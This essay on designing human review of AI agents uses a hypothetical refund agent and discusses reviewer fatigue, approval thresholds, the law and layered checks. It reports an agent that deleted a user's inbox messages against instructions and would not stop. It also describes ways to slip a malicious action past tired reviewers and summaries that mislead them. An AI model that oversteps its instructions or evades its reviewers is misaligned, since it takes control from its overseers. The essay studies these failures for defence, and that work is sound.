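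Many of the people who sign such filings aren't lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) found 114 American cases that involved lawyers and 160 in which people represented themselves. Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the firms involved. This suggests that lack of time and staff plays a part, but Pfefferkorn doesn't compare that figure with small firms' share of all litigation, so it doesn't show how much riskier small firms are.

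Senior reviewers and those at large firms can also miss errors. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience who announced his resignation after filing a brief with fabricated quotations. It also describes a lawyer at one of the largest American firms whose citations were rejected by a court. She asked the court to reconsider in a motion with even more invented citations, and her firm paid over $55,000 in the other side's legal fees.

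In many of these cases, the lawyer hadn't checked the citations, whereas the physicians were trying to find the right answer and still followed bad advice. The legal cases are therefore evidence that a signature doesn't prove anyone checked the work, but not that checking fails. A new court rule described by UNC Law Library requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule will help if it prompts lawyers to look up those authorities, but Pfefferkorn expects some to certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file an unchecked brief.

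### Whether reviewing agents erodes skill

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. If they learned to do this by reading mammograms unaided for years, reviewers may lose the skill once agents do most of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

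Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person supervising an agent has to know the task and follow what the agent is doing. People acquire and keep both abilities by doing the work. As the agent takes over, they practise less and lose track of the details, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward smooth explanations whether or not the actions are right.

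Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiments, and the evidence it cites supports some steps of its argument better than others. Overreliance on AI is well documented. For the erosion of skills, the paper cites research on deskilling and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. But connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well someone can notice a faulty database command.

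Their evidence on coding agents consists largely of observations of how developers work and developers' complaints that reviewing is tedious. Experienced developers, for instance, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer could take that shortcut on her first day with an agent, so it doesn't prove that she has lost a skill. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code. Their concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they had lost that understanding. A direct test would measure the same reviewers' catch rates before and after months of working with agents, and compare them with those of similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

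Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents change too quickly for users to adjust. The first point is persuasive, but rapid change also makes it harder to apply findings about older tools to current agents. They describe the feedback loop as a potential one and don't present an agent that has gone through it.

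Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven for people who oversee agents. It needs a different remedy from fatigue. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it can't teach her to work out a refund if she has never done it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which for the shop would mean handling some refunds by hand. This would take little effort, and even if reviewers aren't losing skill, it would give the shop decisions to compare with the agent's.

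### Where careful review works

Review works best when the reviewer can consult something other than the agent. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it or having anyone else review it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented.

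Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation also helps. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. A clerk at the shop could work out the refund from the order and the customer's message before opening the agent's proposal. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the shop can require it for only a limited number of cases.

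Case-specific warnings can direct attention to where it is needed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The per-case rating also depends on the three models, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could reassure a doctor who might otherwise have caught the error.

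People seem to engage more with some requests than with others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people don't approve everything out of habit. However, these rates don't measure how often users catch errors, since a user who prefers another approach may reject a sound plan.

Even an attentive reviewer can make the result worse if she knows less than the system she is overruling. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An August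 2026 JAMA essay, quoted by Medical Economics, argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.

Those comparisons are most informative about tasks in which the person and the model have the same information, as they do with a written case. At the shop, a clerk can phone the customer and ask what happened to the kettle. If the customer says she dropped it, the clerk has a reason to refuse the refund that rereading the order would not have revealed.

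## Deciding what a person must approve, and how to ask

Phoning a customer takes a clerk several minutes, so a shop that pays 1,000 refunds a week can't phone everyone. It has to choose which of the agent's actions are worth a person's time, and ask for approval in a way that gives that person a fair chance of noticing a mistake.

### Four questions about each action

The shop shouldn't let the agent decide which tool calls need approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher at Meta told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input. Only the program that runs the agent can reliably hold a call until a person approves it, and somebody has to tell that program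 in advance which calls to hold.

To decide, the shop can ask four questions about each tool:

1. Can someone undo the action, and at what cost? A clerk can correct a wrong label in a minute, but nobody can recall an email.
2. How much damage could it do at worst? What counts is the largest payment the program would let through, not the usual one. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it graded harm in coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.
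3. Whom does it affect? A developer can accept a risk to her own files, but a customer hasn't agreed to any risk.
4. How soon would an error show? Errors in software tend to surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to check it, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out. A customer who receives too little will complain. One who receives too much may not.

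For the refund agent, the answers might look like this (an illustration, like the shop's other figures):

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Worst loss | When an error shows | First decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | None | Not applicable | Run |
| Mark a claim as "damaged" | In seconds | A wrong stock figure for the shop | At the next stock count | Run |
| Refund up to $200 | If the customer agrees | $200 for the shop or the customer | Soon if too low, perhaps never if too high | Run after code checks |
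| Refund above $200 | If the customer agrees | $5,000 for the shop or the customer | Soon if too low, perhaps never if too high | Ask |
| Delete a customer's account | No | The customer's order history and credit | When she next logs in | Ask |
| Change the bank account that receives the shop's income | Yes, but not the payments already made | A week's income for the shop | At the next bank statement | Never |

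"Never" means that the agent gets no tool for the action.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same sorting in the Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors. They also describe a Singapore government framework with four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, limits set by the user, and unusual behaviour. A list of tools isn't enough to identify unusual behaviour. A $40 refund is routine, but a fifth one to the same customer in a month is not, so the program also has to check past refunds.

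People will disagree about how to sort actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a language model labelled 125 actions of a coding agent three times, as a different kind of reviewer each time. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe. Personas played by a model can't show how much real reviewers would differ, but a team could find out by having two people fill in the table separately.

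A model can sort tools when there are too many to sort by hand, though it makes mistakes. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and input format, and tested it on 120 tools that included many difficult cases. If a user had forbidden a category of action, the classifier would have let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the others. It also classified the tool rather than the individual call, so it couldn't distinguish a $4 payment from a $4,000 one.

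### When a review is worth its cost

The table gives a first guess, and some arithmetic can correct it. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and R the cost of one review. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L × c > R

Suppose 2% of the shop's largest refunds are wrong, each wrong one costs $5,000, and the reviewer catches 60% of them. A review then saves an average of 2% × $5,000 × 60% = $60, well above its $20 cost. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a review would save an average of $13.60, which is less than it costs. A review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%.

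The rule can also set the refund amount above which the shop asks a person to approve. With the same error rate and a 60% catch rate, a $20 review pays for itself only on refunds above about $1,700. The $200 limit in the table is much too low, unless refunds just above it are wrong at least one time in six. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the limit would rise to about $7,400.

The error probability should be the chance that an action is still wrong after passing the code checks, because review adds no benefit for errors that software would have stopped. If the shop can usually recover half of a wrong payment, L is the other half. The cost of a review includes the delay and the cost of stopping correct actions by mistake. If the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs $40 in extra work, that adds about $2 per review.

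*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a similar calculation, with a penalty of 50 for letting a dangerous action through and 1 for interrupting a person. If the reviewer catches every dangerous action, asking is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 2%. On the paper's deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was therefore to ask about almost everything. But if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, the threshold rises to about 15%.

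The rule works badly for rare disasters. If an error would cost $2 million and has a probability of one in 100,000, a review with a 60% catch rate saves only $12. But the shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a probability of one in 10,000, at which the review would save $120. It should ask a person to approve such actions regardless of the calculation or, better, not let the agent take them. Harm to someone's health or rights doesn't fit into L, and the law sometimes requires a review regardless of how much it saves.

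### Approving a plan, an action or the finished work

A clerk who approves an agent's plan makes one decision about many actions. Because plans leave out details, she should also approve limits that software can enforce. For a plan to "refund the customers with faulty kettles", the limits might be at most 30 refunds of up to $40 each, all for kettles from one delivery. The software then holds any tool call outside those limits.

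Approving actions one at a time is more precise than approving a plan, but it requires far more decisions. It suits actions that the plan couldn't specify and actions that could cause a large enough loss to justify their own review. Reviewing finished work lets a person compare cases. A clerk looking at a day's queued refunds may notice that four are going to the same address, which she would miss if she approved them hours apart.

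Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The whole difference could arise even if they read both equally carefully, because a plan contains many actions. If users object to 3% of individual actions, independently of one another, and reject a plan when they object to anything in it, they will reject 39% of plans that contain 16 actions. Anthropic suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex, but the percentages alone don't establish that, or that people read plans more carefully.

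People may also reject a plan because of a preference rather than an error, but the rejection takes only a few minutes and may save an hour of unwanted work. Reviewing plans certainly requires fewer decisions than answering permission prompts, but Anthropic's test with dangerous commands covered only the prompts, so it doesn't show whether people catch more errors in plans.

Companies already combine several forms of approval. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple yes or no, or can hand the action to a person who changes its details. These descriptions of the designs don't include how many errors each one stops.

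### Standing rules and the appeal of "ask"

Users could also decide in advance, by writing rules that the program applies to every later action. Yan tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. In August 2026, 113 Americans supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

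One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Decided what a model referred | Wrote standing rules |
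|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and the group with the model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

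Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule only leads back to approving actions one by one, which explains why the rules did little to stop overreach, but not why the third group did worse than people who had no rules. The difference arose at the prompts, where the third group approved two-thirds of the overreach it saw. If it had approved each kind of overreach as often as the first group did, it would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than the first group.

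Yan did not establish why. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who remained may have been more permissive to begin with, but that can explain at most part of the difference. In the third group, 19 of the 31 people who saw a prompt to add $12 travel insurance approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the first. Even if the third group's other four members had all seen the prompt and refused, its approval rate would have been 54%, against 35% in the first group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but that is a guess.

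Participants also welcomed some of the overreach. In every group, more than 80% of those asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. The gap in approvals is just as wide when that action is excluded (61% against 32%). No real money or data was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment ended, though the gap was larger, at 25 points, among those who joined before then.

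Choosing "ask" postpones the decision between "allow" and "never". Every attempt to read private information in the study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, but participants couldn't have known beforehand that every attempt would be overreach, so "ask" was an understandable choice. Yan suggests showing users examples of what a rule would cover, and offering narrower rules once a pattern appears, such as "allow" for a recipient whose messages the user has approved several times. For reversible actions, the program could count down a few seconds and proceed unless the user cancels. Yan hasn't tested these ideas. A company that knows its agent's job can already choose "never" for everything the job doesn't need.

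### How many requests one person can handle

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens when each request makes the reviewer less attentive to the next. It is a simulation published in June 2026 and not an experiment with people. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity C. Beyond that, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. After ℓ requests, it is

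r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and is least accurate from the 65th onward. In the simulation, a model gives a risk score to each of 125 actions, 83 of which are risky enough to need approval or a block. Actions that score above a chosen threshold go to the reviewer. The table compares the safest threshold with sending her every action.

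| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking too rarely lets the risk score's mistakes through, while asking too often tires the reviewer. An attacker could exploit that fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, a policy that refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that refers 26% of routine actions remains effective until about 100 harmless ones.

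The result follows from the assumption that attention declines with each request, as the paper says. The numbers don't describe any real reviewer. The formula assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and it doesn't account for rest. Yan's participants don't fit the model well either, because those who saw fewer prompts approved more overreach, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The simulation shows that more approval requests can make a system less safe, but not at what point this happens.

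A shop can still ration its reviewers' attention. Suppose a clerk can review 20 requests a day with care. The shop ranks the day's requests by how much each review should save (p × L × c) per minute of her time, and sends her the top 20. If reviewing the 21st would also save much more than it costs, the shop needs a second reviewer, because sending the first one 40 requests would lower c for all of them.

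### What the request should show

Suppose that the agent proposes to refund $1,900 for an espresso machine because a café reports that it leaks. A prompt reading "Approve refund on order 58377?" gives the clerk nothing to judge. A better request has five parts:

| Part | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | $1,900 goes to the café's card today, and the shop can't recall it |
| Evidence | The café's message and photo, the order, the delivery date and the clause of the policy |
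| Uncertainty | The photo shows water under the machine, but not where it came from |
| Alternatives | Repair it for $150, replace it, or ask for a video |
| Editing | Fields to change the amount or the remedy, and a way to return the request with a question |

Software should copy the evidence into the request from the original records, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake and hide the facts from the clerk. Bengio and colleagues cite research from Anthropic in which models' written reasoning did not always match how they had reached their answers, and a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. The request should also repeat what the customer asked for, because the clerk can spot overreach only by comparing the proposed action with the original task.

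Describing a specific gap in the evidence, such as "The photo doesn't show the source of the water," is more useful than giving a percentage because the clerk then knows what to find out. A rating of "90% confident" is of little use to her unless the shop's tests have shown that the agent is more confident when it is right.

A yes-or-no choice also makes it hard to correct a proposal that is nearly right. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, therefore lets reviewers approve, edit or reject a proposal. After an edit, the program should run its code checks again, because the reviewer may have mistyped an amount. It should then execute only the exact call the clerk approved, and do nothing if she doesn't answer.

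Clearly worded prompts don't by themselves stop people from approving overreach. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, gave the amount or recipient involved, and didn't recommend approval. People who were asked to approve every action still agreed to 40% of the overreach.

### An approver with nothing to gain

If the shop pays a clerk by the number of claims she closes, she earns money in seconds by approving a refund, while refusing one starts an argument with the customer. She may then approve refunds she has good reason to doubt. Better evidence or more training won't change this, because she already notices the problem.

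Users of coding agents are in a similar position because the person who approves a command is usually the one who wants the job finished. Anthropic says that teams and companies using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those who adopt it may be more productive anyway, but the figure gives an idea of how much work developers believe they lose by stopping to read each prompt. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic also found that greater autonomy gives users an incentive to oversee an agent less.

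Accountants have long dealt with this by separating duties, so that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. The shop can do the same by having large refunds approved by someone whose pay doesn't depend on her decision. She also needs the authority to refuse. If her manager criticises her for every bad payment but never for a delay, she will stop too many good ones, so the shop should track both kinds of mistake.

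An independent approver knows less than the user about what the user wanted. Only the developer can say whether an old branch still matters to him, for example. It therefore makes sense to ask the user what he meant, and somebody else whether an action would harm other people.

### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An agent that refunds kettles would normally fall outside this requirement. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such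 as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The system must let these people understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve each decision. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border control.

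A provider could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act by supplying good oversight controls, even if nobody ever used them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that focusing on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who isn't allowed to refuse would clearly fail that test, but whether a qualified clerk who approves everything satisfies the law depends on how regulators check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The clerk who approves everything would pass a checklist but fail an experiment.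 The word "effectively" in Article 14 supports using experiments, although checklists are much cheaper.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it is stricter about nominal review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing a loan has such an effect, but refusing a refund for a kettle probably doesn't. Companies may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

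A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone click "approve". Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful, not a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a loan officer reviews the case but nearly always follows the score.

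### California's rule on dismissals

A California law that passed on 30 September 2026 is more specific about what the reviewer must do. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision" using the data behind the output or other relevant information. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

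A manager who approves a dismissal without looking at anything would break this law, because he would not have corroborated the system's output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. In a dispute, once it is clear that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't rely primarily on the system, so it has good reason to keep records of each review.

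A weak review could still comply with the law. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the bill became law, says the reviewer will need to examine evaluations, personnel files, work products, peer reviews and interviews, but the law offers these only as examples. The reviewer may use the same data as the system, so if a faulty sensor recorded an employee as absent, the reviewer could check that sensor's log and wrongly confirm the absence. The law doesn't define "primarily" or require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a careful review might cost, although employers can also face punitive damages and the other side's legal fees.

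### Who answers for the agent's mistake

None of these rules allows a company to pass responsibility to its software. Air Canada tried to do so in a dispute that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused to pay. According to *AI Safety for Business*, an IBTimes Australia opinion piece by a lawyer who runs an AI company, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

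Such a ruling binds only the two parties, so other courts needn't follow it. But its reasoning is conventional, so a company that lets an agent make promises to customers should expect to have to keep them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. No person had reviewed the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a review would have helped the airline. A company that can show what its reviewers checked and how many errors they catch would have a better argument that it took reasonable care than one that can show only a list of approvals. Neither company could argue that the reviewer is liable to the customer in its place.

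## Combining the checks and testing that they work

A clerk who approves a large refund usually sees it after code checks and a model reviewer have passed it. The number of wrong refunds that reach customers therefore depends on all three checks, and especially on whether each one catches errors the others miss.

### One month of refunds

Suppose that the refund agent proposes 10,000 refunds in a month and that 200 of them (2%) are wrong. (All the shop's figures are an illustration.) The shop uses three checks in turn:

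- Code checks examine every refund. They catch 60% of the wrong ones and stop 0.5% of the correct ones.
- A model reviewer examines whatever passes, at 2 cents a refund. It catches 75% of the wrong ones and stops 2% of the correct ones.
- A clerk reviews the 250 largest refunds that pass both, all above $1,700. Five are wrong, and she catches three. She also stops 5% of the correct ones.

Each review costs $20. The clerk also settles every refund that the software stops, at the same cost. For now, we'll assume she always settles these correctly.

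| Check | Wrong refunds left | Correct refunds stopped | Cost | Delay for a refund that passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | $0 | None |
| Code checks | 80 | 49 | $3,380 | Under a second |
| Model reviewer | 20 | 195 | $5,300 | A few seconds |
| Clerk (largest refunds) | 17 | 12 | $5,000 | Hours |

Together the checks catch 91.5% of the wrong refunds and stop 2.6% of the correct ones. Stopping one wrong refund costs $28 with the code checks, $88 with the model reviewer and about $1,700 with the clerk. The clerk's review is worth its cost only because the refunds she reviews are so large. The model reviewer is cheap to run, but almost three-quarters of its cost comes from the time the clerk spends on its false alarms. If a typical wrong refund loses the shop $60, the model reviewer isn't worthwhile until the shop reduces those false alarms or uses it only for larger refunds.

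Waiting for human approval can take much longer than the review itself. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that ran on a practice account at live market prices and proposed changes to its own strategies. The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on six of these proposals, and over one weekend took more than three days.

### Checks that miss the same errors

The table assumes that the model reviewer does as well on the errors the code checks missed as it does on errors in general. But errors that get past one check are often harder to catch than average. Suppose the reviewer would still catch 150 of the 200 wrong refunds if it saw them all, but 110 of those 150 are among the 120 that the code checks stop. It then catches only 40 of the other 80, which leaves 40 errors instead of 20. If ten of the remaining errors are among the largest refunds and the clerk catches four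 of them, 36 wrong refunds go out instead of 17.

Multiplying the three miss rates would have given 40% × 25% × 40% = 4%, or 8 wrong refunds. That estimate is too low because the misses overlap and because the clerk sees only 250 refunds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a common picture of layered protection as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up. Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the holes line up purely by chance.

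*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on 560 harmful agent actions. One check was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models. The table also includes Anthropic's test, in which paid testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands.

| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
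|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules and a model reviewer (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model reviewers (Yang) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Auto mode and a tester (Anthropic) | 11.0% and 86.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. If P is the share of harmful actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates, then

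n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Together, the two model reviewers are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers (ln(0.052)/ln(0.105)), while the rules combined with a model reviewer are equivalent to about 2.1. Using a second reviewer from a different company gave no clear advantage.

A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud computing, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer harmful actions. But the extension caught nothing that a group of three model reviewers had missed.

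The near-independence of rules and models may not hold everywhere. Developers had tuned and patched the rules using much of the test data. On the cloud actions, the rules missed 52.9% before the extension, so they added little protection there, even if they were independent of the models. Both kinds of check missed most of 558 risky pieces of code from another team, and their misses overlapped more. Nobody in the study adapted attacks to get past the checks.

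### What a person adds

In Anthropic's test, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Stopping a command whenever either the testers or auto mode objected would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

The testers added so little mainly because they caught few commands of any kind. Overlap between their misses and auto mode's explains little of the result, since about 100 commands would have gone uncaught if the misses had been independent, compared with the actual 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check was most needed.

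Careful review of a few selected refunds could add much more. The testers saw a long series of mostly routine prompts, whereas the clerk sees about a dozen large refunds per working day, knows why each one needs her attention, and can phone the customer for evidence that neither the code nor the model had. Zhang's operator rejected two of the agent's six proposals, although both had passed every code check. The reason was the operator's belief that semiconductor shares move in cycles, which the proposals did not mention. The operator may have been wrong, and six decisions are very few, but the example shows that a person can contribute something the other checks lack.

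Reviewers' mistakes can also reduce the protection that software provides. The totals in the first table hold only if the clerk correctly settles everything the software stops. If she approves 20% of the 180 wrong refunds that reach her this way, another 36 go out, for a total of 53 instead of 17. Referring a wrong refund to a person therefore stops it only if that person rejects it. In Yang's data, one model reviewer missed 1.4% of harmful actions if every referral to a human counted as caught, but 9.8% if none did.

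When software only flags errors and a person decides whether to correct them, the share of errors corrected is the share the software flags multiplied by the share of those the person corrects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates such a system for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of those flagged, so 64% of visible errors are corrected. Errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income the applicant never reported, go unflagged. Even so, in the simulation, reviewing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. Much of this follows from assumptions about how long checks take and how often they succeed, and Chohlas-Wood notes that AI's ability to find these errors is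 largely unproven.

### Checks inside a long task

Small improvements in checking matter more in long tasks. If a check finds and repairs a share c of step errors, accuracy per step rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

A check that repairs 80% of errors raises 99% per step to 99.8%. Over 100 steps, the chance of complete success rises from 37% to 82%, with the usual caution that real steps aren't independent. If the check can find errors but not repair them, the program can still stop the run:

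| Check after each of 100 steps | Correct result | Run stopped | Finished with an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Finds and repairs 80% of errors | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Finds 80% of errors and stops the run | 37% | 55% | 8% |

Repair gives many more correct results, but stopping leaves fewer silent failures. For payments, the shop might prefer to stop.

A check can also spoil correct steps, for example by persuading the agent to change a right answer. If it spoils a share b of them, accuracy per step is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c. With the same 80% repair rate, spoiling just 1% of correct steps lowers the chance of getting all 100 steps right to 30%, which is worse than having no check. The check helps only if it spoils less than about 0.8% of correct steps.

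*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that audits delivery records with about nine layers of rules. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 decide the 13% to 20% of cases that went to a fallback stage, the system's accuracy fell on all three test sets.

### Few organisations have measured the whole system

Many organisations combine checks, but few publish how well the combination works. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on people to check agents' outputs and 52% used model reviewers. These figures don't measure how many errors the checks catch.

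The published account closest to the refund example is *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026). It describes an agent that handles refunds, compensation and complaints in seven regions for Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. One model looks for suspicious conversations, another analysis identifies the fault, and an independent reviewer challenges the finding. After five rounds of retraining on confirmed failures, the agent had a confirmed fault in 1.97% of 559 simulated conversations, down from 6.42%. The rate for GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace, was 4.60%.

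These rates are lower bounds, because a conversation counts as faulty only if the inspection confirms it. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many faults each stage misses, so their results show that the agent improved but not how much protection each check provides.

Zhang reports what each check stopped, but only for one operator. During five weeks in which the trading agent could change its strategies without approval, the code checks rejected none of its 56 revisions. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days. The operator may have removed some of them for other reasons, but the removals suggest that the operator still reviewed changes, but after they were made. None of these accounts has a figure the shop could use for its own checks, so the shop has to test those checks itself.

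### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that the shop inserts to see whether a check finds it. The shop can take a correct refund, change $40 to $100, and mark it so that the payment program will never pay it. The shop should run every check on each planted error, even after one check has caught it, because otherwise it can't count how many errors two checks both miss.

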